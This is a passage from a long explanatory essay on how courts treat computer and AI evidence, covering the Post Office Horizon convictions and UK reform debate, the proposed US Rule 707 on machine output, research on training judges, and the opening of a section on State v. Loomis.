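But a sub-postmaster typically had nothing to offer except a shortfall that she could not explain, and a thief could claim the same. To use the shortfall as evidence about Horizon, she needed to know what the system had done with her transactions or whether other branches had seen the same thing. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that, in general, the evidence needed for rebuttal is unlikely to be available without access to the system. The defence in Pickett faced a similar problem with secret DNA software, and the New Jersey judges eased it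 by accepting examples of faults in similar programs. The sub-postmasters could have cited faults in Horizon itself if anyone had told them about those faults.

Fujitsu kept three kinds of record that would have helped:

- **Audit data**, a complete record of every keystroke at a branch, from which an investigator could follow each transaction.
- **PEAKs**, reports that Fujitsu opened when the helpline passed a sub-postmaster's problem to its investigators.
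- **Known Error Logs**, or KELs, higher-level documents that drew on the PEAKs.

Some defendants asked for audit data. The Post Office had to spend time and money to get it from Fujitsu, and in disputes it used less reliable management data instead. The Court of Appeal knew of no civil or criminal case before the High Court litigation in which the Post Office had disclosed any PEAKs or KELs.

### Seema Misra's trial

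Seema Misra ran the post office in West Byfleet, Surrey, where Horizon showed a shortfall of more than £70,000. She admitted false accounting but denied theft, and stood trial in October 2010. Hers was one of the few cases in which the defence used an expert to challenge Horizon directly.

Misra's lawyers asked repeatedly for Horizon records and tried to have the case stopped because they had received too few. Their expert, Charles McLachlan, could describe ways in which a system like Horizon might produce a false shortfall, but he did not have the error logs that would have shown whether any of these faults had occurred. The prosecution called Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who knew the system's internal workings and vouched for it. The jury had to decide which expert to believe, and it convicted Misra. The judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

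Three Post Office solicitors learned of a bug in Horizon a few days before the trial and did not tell the defence, according to *On Trusting Technology*, a post on the actuaries' forum GoActuary. The bug was in the online version of Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in 2010, so it could not have caused Misra's earlier shortfall. Disclosure would still have helped her lawyers, because the bug undercut the prosecution's portrayal of Horizon as robust and would have given them grounds to ask what other faults Fujitsu had recorded. The Post Office's barrister at the trial, Warwick Tatford, later acknowledged the disclosure failures to the public inquiry into Horizon and said he was ashamed.

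An internal note from 2010 described a bug in Horizon that could make a branch appear to balance when it had really made a loss or a gain. The bug was affecting about 40 branches, and nobody had told them. Staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office considered three remedies. Fujitsu could write a correction into the branch's accounts, which might raise "questions of 'tampering'". The Post Office could correct the figures through its normal refund process, but this might reveal to branches "that Horizon can lose data". Or the Post Office could leave the accounts alone and write off the loss. The note also listed a possible effect on ongoing court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data.

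Two months before Misra's trial, Rod Ismay, a senior Post Office manager, wrote a report defending Horizon. He cited the record of prosecutions as support for the view that sub-postmasters were guilty and Horizon was not at fault. This reasoning was circular, much like the string of TrueAllele rulings that the New Jersey judges criticised, because courts had convicted people on the basis that Horizon seemed reliable. Ismay also warned against commissioning an independent review, because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and any sign of doubt would mean halting every prosecution.

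In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, concluded that Jenkins had failed in his duties as an expert witness by not mentioning bugs he knew about. The Post Office did not pass this advice to Misra's lawyers for another seven years.

### Bates v Post Office

The error logs came out in a civil case. About 580 claimants, led by a former sub-postmaster named Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. Pooling their claims let them pay for a long technical fight that no single defendant could have afforded. They also got a trial that focused on Horizon rather than on one person's honesty. The High Court judge, Peter Fraser, gave his technical ruling, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd*, in December 2019.

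Each side had a computer expert, and the court had the two experts set out their points of agreement in joint statements. Jason Coyne, for the claimants, worked largely from the PEAKs and KELs. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, relied partly on a statistical estimate of how much money bugs could have cost the branches, but Fraser rejected the estimate. By the end, both experts agreed that numerous bugs existed. The Post Office still denied that any of the claimants had lost money through Horizon, a position Fraser called "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat".

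Fraser found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, 22 of which had left a lasting effect on some accounts. He called the original version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The online version was somewhat better, but until February 2017 it did not justify the confidence the Post Office expressed in it.

He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing. If Fujitsu inserted a transaction, the accounts would show it as the sub-postmaster's own. This undermined the prosecutors' assumption that only people in the branch could have made the entries.

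Error logs are a promising way to find faults because they start from results that went wrong. Someone who reads source code may find thousands of flaws and still not know whether any of them mattered, as happened with New Jersey's breath tester. A log entry records a symptom at a post office branch and sometimes its cause, and it can show that unconnected people in different towns have reported the same problem.

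One PEAK from April 2001 concerned "phantom sales", transactions that appeared without anyone making them. Several branches had reported them, and Royal Mail engineers saw them when they visited one of these branches. Fujitsu still attributed the problem to operator error, a conclusion that Fraser found "simply and entirely unsupportable". The log therefore contained good evidence of a fault, but its diagnosis was wrong and would have misled anyone who read nothing else.

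A log also leaves out whatever nobody reported or investigated, and it cannot show whether a known bug affected a particular branch in a particular week. Someone has to check the branch's own transactions to find that out, and Fraser could think of no sensible reason for the Post Office not to consult the audit data when a sub-postmaster disputed the accounts. His general finding that there was a "material risk" that Horizon had caused shortfalls did not establish how much of any one person's shortfall was real.

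### Quashing the convictions

The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that investigates possible miscarriages of justice, sent 42 cases to the Court of Appeal, which quashed 39 of the convictions in April 2021. The judges did not have to trace each shortfall to a bug, because a material risk that Horizon had caused it was enough. Where the case had depended on Horizon being reliable, the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose had made a fair trial impossible. The court also held that prosecuting these people at all was an affront to its conscience, including some who had pleaded guilty, as Solicitors Journal's *Going postal* notes. The other three appeals failed because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to those cases. The Court of Appeal (2021) quashed further convictions that July.

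The ruling came eighteen years after the earliest of the 42 convictions, and most people convicted in Horizon cases had still not appealed by the start of 2024. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions. Nobody had to apply or prove anything about their own branch. The Act excluded people whose appeals the Court of Appeal had already rejected, which left them worse off than people who had never appealed.

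### The argument over reform

Neither the appeal nor the Act changed the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence that software *generates*, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. It suggested leaving out material that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages, photographs, phone extraction reports and breathalyser readouts.

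This line is sensible for a text message, where the dispute is usually about who sent it. It is much harder to defend for a breathalyser, whose software calculates an alcohol level from a sensor reading and may do so incorrectly. Systems that only store material can fail too. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* describes a bug in the English court service's software that lost or overwrote evidence, or made it seem lost.

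Some people doubt that the presumption was the real problem. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says its writer knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. DIGIT reports the government's view that deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence caused the miscarriages of justice, and that a different presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. This objection is strong, because even if section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office could probably have found someone at Fujitsu to testify that Horizon was operating properly. The reform most likely to have helped Misra is a duty to hand over the error logs before relying on the figures. Nine lawyers and computer scientists recommended a similar duty in 2020, in a paper the ministry had requested. They proposed that the party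 relying on a computer first disclose the computer's known faults, and provide fuller proof only if doubts remained.

The main objection to dropping the presumption is that doing so would slow down routine cases. In February 2026 the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have brought back section 69. The campaign group JUSTICE supported it in *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026). The justice minister, Alison Levitt, accepted that defendants find it extremely difficult to prove that a computer was faulty. But she said that courts now receive emails, driving-licence printouts, medical records and police records every day, and that such a broad rule could "bring the criminal courts to a standstill", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She saw a much better case for a rule limited to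 convictions based solely or mainly on a computer's evidence.

In March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version, set out in Parallel Parliament. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. A judge would have had to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This seems to answer most of the objection, since few defendants have reason to dispute a licence printout, although the courts would have had to decide what counts as a reasonable challenge. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence*, had proposed another way to limit the burden, with three tiers of scrutiny that the prosecution would have to meet.

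James Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, based a second reply on a letter from Levitt herself. According to the letter, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Arbuthnot observed that criminal justice in those countries had not ground to a halt. The comparison is encouraging but limited evidence, because a formal requirement may require little more than a signature on a certificate.

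Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt indicated that she would address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. Arbuthnot complained that this left the presumption in place, and asked what would happen in civil courts. Beeban Kidron, a crossbench peer, asked how anyone harmed by a glitch would make their case without proper access to the system. Parallel Parliament's record shows no answer from the minister to Kidron's question. Meanwhile, the first appeal over Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

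The bill became law in May 2026, and the presumption still appears to be in force late in the year. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee met in June, and its *Minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. In a discussion of expert witnesses, they record the committee's view that the rules it writes cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also common law. If the same reasoning applies to it, new rules could make prosecutors disclose error logs, but removing the presumption would take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

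## Proposed Rule 707: an admissibility test for machine output

The Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked before a jury saw its figures. A party in an American federal court may also be able to avoid proving that a machine works if it offers the machine's result without an expert, because Rule 702 may not apply. In 2025 the committee that drafts the federal evidence rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. Because the draft drew heavy criticism, the committee rewrote it in May 2026 and postponed a decision. The rule has not taken effect and may never do so.

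### Evidence without an expert

A party can offer a machine's output without an expert in two ways. It can file a certificate under Rule 902(13) attesting to the electronic process behind the record, instead of calling a witness. Or it can call a witness who, in the words of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), merely "pressed the button" and does not know how the system works.

The main test for machine output offered without an expert is Rule 901(b)(9), which deals with authentication. To meet it, a party has to describe the system and offer evidence that its results are accurate, but the judge only has to decide that a reasonable jury could find them accurate. Under Rule 702, which governs expert testimony, the judge has to find that the method is more likely than not reliable. A judge who thinks an output is probably wrong may therefore have to exclude it if an expert presents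 it but admit it if it is offered without one.

*United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail, shows how little evidence can satisfy Rule 901(b)(9). As a trial, a witness named Karen mailed an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, to her brother, and it arrived. She then mailed one to her own home and traced it to Gafford's address. Gafford objected that she could not explain how the device worked, but the appeals court held that her testimony met the rule. The trial was sensible, but one success is little evidence of how often a tracker is wrong. In a memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), Capra, the committee's reporter, thought that this foundation could have been enough only under Rule 901's low standard.

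Authentication can also keep evidence out. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case in New York, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages with a certificate that the files came from a European police storage device. Defence experts believed someone had probably used AI to make the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without better evidence of their accuracy. Capra approved of the caution but pointed out the judge had arguably used the wrong rule, because authentication concerns where an item came from. No federal rule requires all evidence to be reliable.

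### What the draft covered

Proposed Rule 707, published in August 2025 and reproduced in a later report by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), applied to machine-generated evidence "offered without an expert witness" that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it satisfied Rule 702. To decide whether the rule applied, the judge would have to ask whether a person reaching the same conclusion would need to be an expert. A dashcam video would fall outside the rule because it only records what happened. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the committee's example of evidence the rule would cover, an AI diagnostic report in a malpractice case concluding that a doctor had missed a diagnosis.

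The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". In its note, the committee gave a mercury thermometer, an electronic scale and a battery-operated digital thermometer as examples, and explained that the exemption would prevent pointless litigation over everyday devices. A separate rule already lets judges take "judicial notice" of facts that nobody can reasonably dispute, such as a distance on Google Maps.

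Suppose a detective investigating a robbery runs a still from a shop's camera through a facial recognition program, which searches a million photographs and returns the defendant's. At trial, the detective testifies about the match and explains that she ran the program as she was trained to. Under Rule 901(b)(9), that might be enough. Under Rule 707, the prosecution would also have to show that the still was clear enough, that the program's training data was suitable, that the program had performed well in tests, and that those tests resembled this search.

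The last requirement matters even for a good program. A program that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers will rarely produce a false match when it compares the still with one suspect's photograph, but it will produce about ten when it searches photographs of a million strangers. A detective who only ran the program could not explain this to the jury.

Rule 707 would come too late for some people who are wrongly arrested because of machine output, since police do not need admissible evidence to make an arrest. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued over his arrest and jailing in St. Louis, which he said rested largely on a false facial recognition match. He claimed that the database consisted mostly of people of colour who had received traffic tickets, and that nobody had trained the officers to use the software. A judge let the claim about training proceed in 2025.

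### Publication and postponement

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's timeline. The Standing Committee, which oversees the drafting committees, agreed in June. Public comment ran from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026, and thirteen witnesses testified at two hearings in January. The committee received more than 70 written comments. Of the 59 that Capra counted as addressing Rule 707, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

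On 7 May 2026 the committee discussed three possible rewrites and preferred the middle one. The members agreed that the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but unanimously decided to hear from technologists and trial lawyers first, at a small conference in the autumn. The Standing Committee therefore had no Rule 707 proposal to vote on when it met on 3–4 June, and received only a report that the work would continue. The conference was also due to consider a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, meaning fabricated evidence that a party passes off as genuine.

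The rewrite could have taken effect in December 2028 if it had been published in 2026. After the postponement, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) noted that any version was more than three years away. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice, says the conference is in October and lists as its first question whether the two drafts are necessary at all. The project now seems to be losing support. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" it, amid concerns about burdens on litigators, slow rulemaking and how to define AI.

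### Is the rule needed?

The Department of Justice, whose prosecutors would often have to meet the new test, argued that existing rules were adequate and that supporters had shown only "a handful of anecdotal cases". It relied on the authentication rules, Rule 403 and Rule 611(a). Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value, and Rule 611(a) gives the judge control over how the parties present evidence.

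Capra's reply on the law is convincing. Appeals courts have held that a judge applying Rule 403 must assume evidence is true when weighing its value, so judges cannot use the rule to exclude evidence as unreliable. Capra also once collected 25 kinds of action judges had taken under Rule 611(a), and none involved excluding unreliable evidence.

He also argued that judges already demand proof of reliability when an expert relies on AI. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute from 2024, an expert had checked his damages calculation with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot. The expert could not remember what he had typed or explain how Copilot had reached its answer. The court tried Copilot itself, got a different figure each time it entered the same prompt, and found no evidence that the tool was reliable. It would be odd to excuse a party from this proof because it did not call an expert. *Weber*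 also shows that a court can learn something useful about a system by running it, without access to its internals.

It is harder to establish how often parties offer AI evidence without an expert. Of the commenters who discussed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it premature. Some civil lawyers had never seen such evidence, while criminal lawyers said they were already seeing it. The public defenders supported the rule for this reason. Nicole Owens, the federal public defender for Idaho, testified that prosecutors were introducing the results of analytical tools through police witnesses and case agents who could not explain them. Civil and criminal lawyers may both be right about their own courts. Published opinions are also a poor measure of the problem, because a defence lawyer who does not recognise a weak output will not object to it.

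The department was also concerned that hearings would focus on a tool more than on one expert's opinion, so a single ruling could affect many later cases and lawyers would choose which cases to contest with that in mind. This is a drawback for prosecutors who use the same product everywhere. It could also be an advantage, because one careful hearing is better than dozens of courts admitting a tool unexamined. But later courts would rely on a poor hearing just as easily, as the New Jersey judges feared had happened with TrueAllele.

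### Which machines?

The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, complained that the term "machine-generated" covered "every type of machine imaginable", including appliances and mobile phones. Other lawyers feared that the rule would also cover emails, truck logs and fetal heart monitors. Capra replied that they had misread the draft, which covered only output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. He said the text could have used just "evidence" and meant the same thing.

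He is right about emails, but the line is less clear for a product that both copies and analyses data. Roth, who first suggested the rule, and Owens both gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool for extracting the contents of phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert. If the software then works out which contacts matter most, it is doing an analyst's job. A court would have to separate the two functions, and the lawyer offering the results may not know where copying ends and analysis begins.

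In response to objections, the committee's May draft drops the exemption for simple instruments, which almost nobody had liked, and replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". Following a 2020 statute, it defines the new term as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by people, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. This should reassure lawyers about their emails, but Roth had warned that the term might exclude ordinary software such as blood-alcohol programs. The faulty Horizon system would probably fall outside the new definition, and Karen's AirTag might too.

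### Would it let more AI evidence in?

Some opponents thought the draft would backfire. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise law firm, warned in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that it would "open the door to more unreliable testimony, not less". The firm argued that a party offering computer output without an expert should have to meet a higher standard than "more likely than not", which suits human witnesses because the other side can cross-examine them. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers feared that the draft would encourage parties to remove experts from trials altogether.

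Roth and Capra answered that courts can already admit machine output without an expert, and that Rule 707 would add a requirement where there is now almost none. They are right about the law. But the critics had identified a weakness in the drafting, because the published rule did not mention a need for experts. The committee warned only in its note that a party would find the test difficult, and sometimes impossible, to meet without one. Lawyers for Civil Justice objected that a note cannot control the text of a rule.

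The May draft puts the warning in the rule. A party would "ordinarily" have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and a court could rely on other proof only "in exceptional circumstances". The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice. The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted an expert in every case, because the other side cannot question a document and the documents often come from the company that sells the tool. These are good reasons to distrust a vendor's brochure, but they apply less to a large independent study. Capra expected more tools to have such studies in future and did not want the rule to become outdated.

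### What would change for the judge

Rule 707's main effect would be that when a court cannot tell whether an output is right, the doubt counts against the party offering the output, as it already does under Rule 702.

The committee also considered cases in which nobody can explain how a system reached its result. In its note, it advises judges to exclude such evidence in most cases. A party could still get the evidence admitted by having an expert show how the developers trained the system and by producing validation studies with low error rates. This is a sensible compromise, because testing has revealed much more about STRmix than reading its code has, but it depends on the quality of the tests. A law review article by Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, which Capra excerpted for the committee, describes a program that learned to identify pictures of horses by detecting a copyright tag that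 appeared only on those pictures. The program would have scored well if its makers had tested it on more pictures from the same collection.

Jurs and DeVito conclude that courts should admit AI evidence only if an expert can trace how the system reached its conclusion. This would exclude most modern machine learning, however well it performed. The committee would instead have the judge consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. Testing the horse program on photographs without the tag, for example, would expose its reliance on the tag. Judges may still have trouble telling a good validation study from a bad one.

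The May note adds practical considerations: whether people independent of the developer have evaluated the system, whether the opponent can get access to it (through a research licence, for example), what records it keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. These would have been useful questions to ask about Horizon and TrueAllele. But the draft gives the judge no new power to make a company grant a licence or hand over its logs. If the company refuses, the judge can exclude the evidence, which hurts the party that needed it but may not affect the company.

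Much of the opaque software that courts see would fall outside Rule 707. Prosecutors present DNA mixture results through experts, so Rule 702 already governs them. The federal rules of evidence do not apply to bail decisions or sentencing, where judges receive risk scores. If AI evidence passed the new test, the jury might still hear it without a witness to cross-examine, because the May draft requires an expert to satisfy the judge but not to testify at trial. Roth assumed that an affidavit could be enough. The committee's suggested safeguard is an instruction telling jurors that machines can make mistakes.

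## Training judges to assess technical evidence

Rule 702 requires judges to tell good validation studies from bad ones, and Rule 707 would too if it takes effect, but most judges have no scientific background. Several researchers have surveyed what judges understand about scientific evidence, but few have measured whether teaching judges changes their decisions. The best measurements come from an economics course for judges.

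### What judges understand

*Asking the gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001), published eight years after Daubert, reports a survey of a representative random sample of 400 American state judges. The researchers interviewed the judges by telephone and followed up with more questions by telephone or post. Response rates were high, at 71% for the interviews and 81% for the follow-up. The questions covered what the judges thought of the Daubert factors, what they took each one to mean and how they might apply it.

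The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers. But only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates.

Under Daubert, judges consider whether a technique can be tested, a question based on the idea of falsifiability. A claim is falsifiable if some observation could show that it is wrong. A laboratory can test the claim "This program links strangers to a sample less than once in 10,000 comparisons" by running the comparisons and counting the false links. The claim "An experienced examiner knows a match when he sees one" can't be tested unless the examiner says what would count as a mistake. A judge who doesn't understand this may accept decades of use as proof that a method works.

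Judges found peer review and general acceptance easier to understand. An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2002), apparently about the same survey, reported that a majority understood both. Judges in the survey gave general acceptance more weight than the other factors, even though it was no longer the deciding test after Daubert.

The survey is now 25 years old, and defining a concept over the telephone is probably harder than applying it with the help of briefs and experts. *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations* (2000) reports an experiment closer to a judge's real task, in which judges read descriptions of an expert's research. The descriptions varied in whether the study was sound and whether a peer-reviewed journal had published it. About 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither difference affected their decisions.

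Judges with scientific training rated the valid study higher than untrained judges did, and rated a study with a confound lower. A confound is a second difference between the things a study compares that could explain the result by itself, such as the copyright tag on the horse photographs. This finding is encouraging, but the training was not randomly assigned, so the trained judges may have differed in other ways.

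*Judges and forensic science education* (Garrett, Gardner and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 164 judges from 39 states. It found no association between judges' earlier training and their view of how reliable forensic methods are. But trained judges were more likely to say that judges should be active gatekeepers and that they were themselves. Training may make judges more willing to ask questions without teaching them which methods are weak. The association could also arise because active judges are more likely to sign up for courses.

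A judge's knowledge of science can't help if nobody questions the evidence. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) describes the case of Cameron Todd Willingham, whom a jury convicted of murdering his children by setting a fire. The state's experts relied on "arson indicators" that nobody had properly tested. A month after the conviction, a leading organisation of fire investigators published a summary of tests in which the indicators failed to distinguish arson from accidents. Willingham appealed for twelve years before his execution in 2004, but during that time nobody asked a court to reconsider whether the testimony was valid.

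In an experiment by Saks and N. J. Schweitzer, people who believed that expert evidence had passed a judge's screening rated it as better and more persuasive than did people who saw it outside a trial. A judge who admits a weak AI output may therefore make jurors trust it more.

### The Manne seminars

In 1976 Henry Manne, an early promoter of the economic analysis of law, founded the Economics Institute for Federal Judges, an intensive two-week course. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel at the organisers' expense, could bring their families, and heard lectures from economists including Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

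Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, matched the attendance records to about 200,000 federal appeals decisions and a million criminal sentences. They studied only judges who attended at some point, and used differences in when they went, because judges who never attended had ruled differently from the others even before the course. For most of the first decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted judges first come, first served, so the year a judge got in was partly luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court hear a similar mix.

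Economists call the method differences-in-differences. In a made-up example, two judges on the same court at first both vote against government agencies in 40% of cases. One takes the course in 1980 and the other in 1984. Between 1981 and 1983, the first judge votes against the agencies 58% of the time and the second 42%. The second judge's 2-point rise is an estimate of how much the first judge's rate would have risen without the course. Subtracting it from the first judge's 18-point rise gives an estimated effect of 16 points.

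After the training, appeals judges voted against labour and environmental agencies an estimated 16 to 17 percentage points more often, and trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase in prison sentences was smaller for drug crimes and not statistically significant. The researchers connect this to instructors, such as Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs.

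The finding about agencies is less secure than its size suggests. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges' votes were already moving in the same direction in the three years before the course. This drift disappears with some reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that judges applied when they were already becoming more conservative. The effect itself disappears if the analysis gives more weight to busier courts and periods. The sentencing result doesn't depend on the weighting and shows no obvious drift before the course, though it is statistically significant only for about the first two years afterward. Despite these doubts, the study is good evidence that a short course can change how judges rule.

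The study does not show that the trained judges ruled better, because it had no independent measure of which rulings were correct. A rise in votes against agencies could mean that judges had been too deferential before the training or that they became too hostile after it. The indirect signs of quality are not encouraging. Later judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often, and those opinions used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less, although the course included some statistics. The judges seem to have learned more about how economists frame a dispute than about how to check an economist's numbers, which is the skill a judge needs to assess a validation study.

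The sentencing result also suggests that training can have side effects, since sentences became harsher even though the course did not emphasise criminal law. If a general course can influence decisions that its teachers barely discussed, it matters who pays for judges' education about AI. A course funded by companies that sell forensic software could leave judges too trusting of such software, even if every lecture were accurate.

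Baye and Wright (2011), in *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, came closer to measuring quality. They collected 714 antitrust rulings from 1996 to 2006 and checked which ones the parties appealed. They reasoned that the parties have usually hired economists, can tell when a judge has misunderstood the economics, and will pay for an appeal only if they think they have found an error. They counted a case as complex if the opinion used at least one of 14 terms, such as "regression" or "econometrics".

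Judges who had taken basic economics courses faced fewer appeals in simple cases. In complex cases, researchers found no evidence that training made a difference. This is discouraging because judges need the most help with complex evidence. However, the sample had only 222 complex cases, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit.

Appeals are also an imperfect measure of error. By 1990, 67 federal appeals judges had taken the same course, so a losing party may have expected them to agree with a trained colleague whether or not the ruling was right. Wright also worked at George Mason University, which housed the centre that ran the training.

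### What judges learn about AI

American judges have had little formal training on AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey sent to a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who answered the question about training, 45.5% said that court administrators had not provided any on AI tools, and about 16% were unsure. When courts did offer training, roughly three in four judges attended. Only 16.7% of district judges, who preside over most federal trials, had attended any, compared with 40% of magistrate judges. The low response rate makes these figures rough, because judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply.

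The researchers studied how judges use AI for work such as legal research. They did not ask judges what a false-positive rate is, or what they would want to know before admitting a facial recognition match. No one seems to have repeated the 2001 survey with questions about AI evidence.

The answers suggest that some judges are unsure what counts as AI. When asked about their work, about 38% said they had never used any of the listed AI products, but 51% said they did not use AI. At least a dozen judges must have reported using a listed product and also said they did not use AI. Some may have used the product too rarely to count it, or may think of an AI feature in a legal database as ordinary search.

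A few people in judges' chambers have run small tests of AI tools. One judge reported that a law clerk had finished a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases the AI memo cited, 10 were fake. A test like this is useful for learning to check citations, but it would not prepare anyone to assess a DNA program, whose mistakes are harder to look up.

The main reference work for federal judges is the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research and education agency, produces with the National Academies. The fourth edition, released on 31 December 2025 according to the law firm Dechert, has new chapters on computer science and on AI, the latter by Baker and Hobart. The Center gives printed copies to the federal judiciary. It had already published a primer, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence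 for Federal Judges* (2023). Judges can consult a book when a case raises the problem, rather than relying on their memory of a course they took years earlier.

Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that an official at the National Center for State Courts, which advises those courts, knew of no state court system that requires judges to take training on using AI.

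*Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (Felsky and Eltis, 2024) was the Canadian Judicial Council's first guidance on AI. It opens with the principle that judges must not delegate their decisions, and its first section is on awareness and education. Eleven courts told *Canadian Lawyer* that these guidelines shape how their judges approach generative AI. But Canada had no mandatory, system-wide training as of June 2026, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI Justice Atlas Canada*.

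Most of this guidance is about judges' own use of AI rather than how to assess AI evidence. A guide from the Office of the Commissioner for Federal Judicial Affairs Canada covers administration, legal analysis and research, and expressly excludes evidence. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) reports that Quebec's courts issued guidelines in September 2026 under which generative AI cannot replace a judge's assessment of the evidence. The guidelines leave that responsibility with judges without helping them carry it out. The guidance for judges in England and Wales, which dates from December 2023, also concentrates on their use of chatbots, though it warns them about AI-written submissions and forged material.

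There appears to be no published evaluation of whether any of these books, courses or guidelines improves rulings on AI evidence. A court system with more applicants than places could run one without much difficulty by assigning places in the first session by lottery. It could then give the judges who attended and those still waiting the same mix of sound and flawed validation studies, and compare how many flaws each group noticed. Unlike the Manne data, the results could be scored against correct answers.

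### Experts, advisers and specialist courts

A court system could also bring expertise to the judges who need it, and commentators on antitrust have proposed several ways to do this. Baye and Wright cite an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, in which only 24% thought that judges "usually" understand the economic issues in a case.

In federal court, Rule 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert, whom both sides can question. Judges have seldom used it. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, only about one federal trial judge in five had ever appointed such an expert, and in 2018 Hans and Saks wrote that courts did so "on occasion". Someone has to pay the expert, and the judge has to recognise early enough that the parties' own experts will not be enough.

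A neutral expert would have been useful in the Anderson case, where the error rates for TrueAllele came from the founder of the company that sells it. But if a company withholds its code, test data and a working copy of the program, the court's expert will have about as little to examine as the defence's expert. A judge may, however, be more willing to order disclosure to an expert the court has chosen.

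A judge can also consult a technical adviser, who explains the science without testifying. This lets the judge ask basic questions without embarrassment. But the parties cannot cross-examine the adviser, so they may have no chance to correct bad advice. Reliable figures on how often courts use advisers are hard to find.

Specialist courts are the most ambitious option. *Antitrust Courts* (2013) treats specialisation as a matter of degree that depends on how much of a court's work is in one field and how much relevant skill or training its judges have. The evidence that technically trained judges do better is thin. Baye and Wright mention a 2001 study of patent cases that found no difference in reversal rates between judges with and without technical backgrounds. AI evidence would also be hard to send to one court, because it appears in murder trials and in disputes over immigration and family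 trusts.

New Jersey's fingerprint hearing, in which one judge has several months to examine a single method, may be a better model than a short course. It would suit forensic software because the same few products appear in many cases, and a judge with that much time and good experts could learn far more about a product than a course can teach. The findings would need regular review as the software changed.

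## State v. Loomis: a secret risk score at sentencing

Forensic software has to pass an admissibility test if someone objects to it. But the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing in Wisconsin or in the federal courts, so a judge can use a risk score that nobody has shown to be reliable. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to prison after reading his score from COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is a trade secret. Loomis appealed, and in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the state's Supreme Court that judges may consider COMPAS scores if written warnings accompany them.

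### The score in the file

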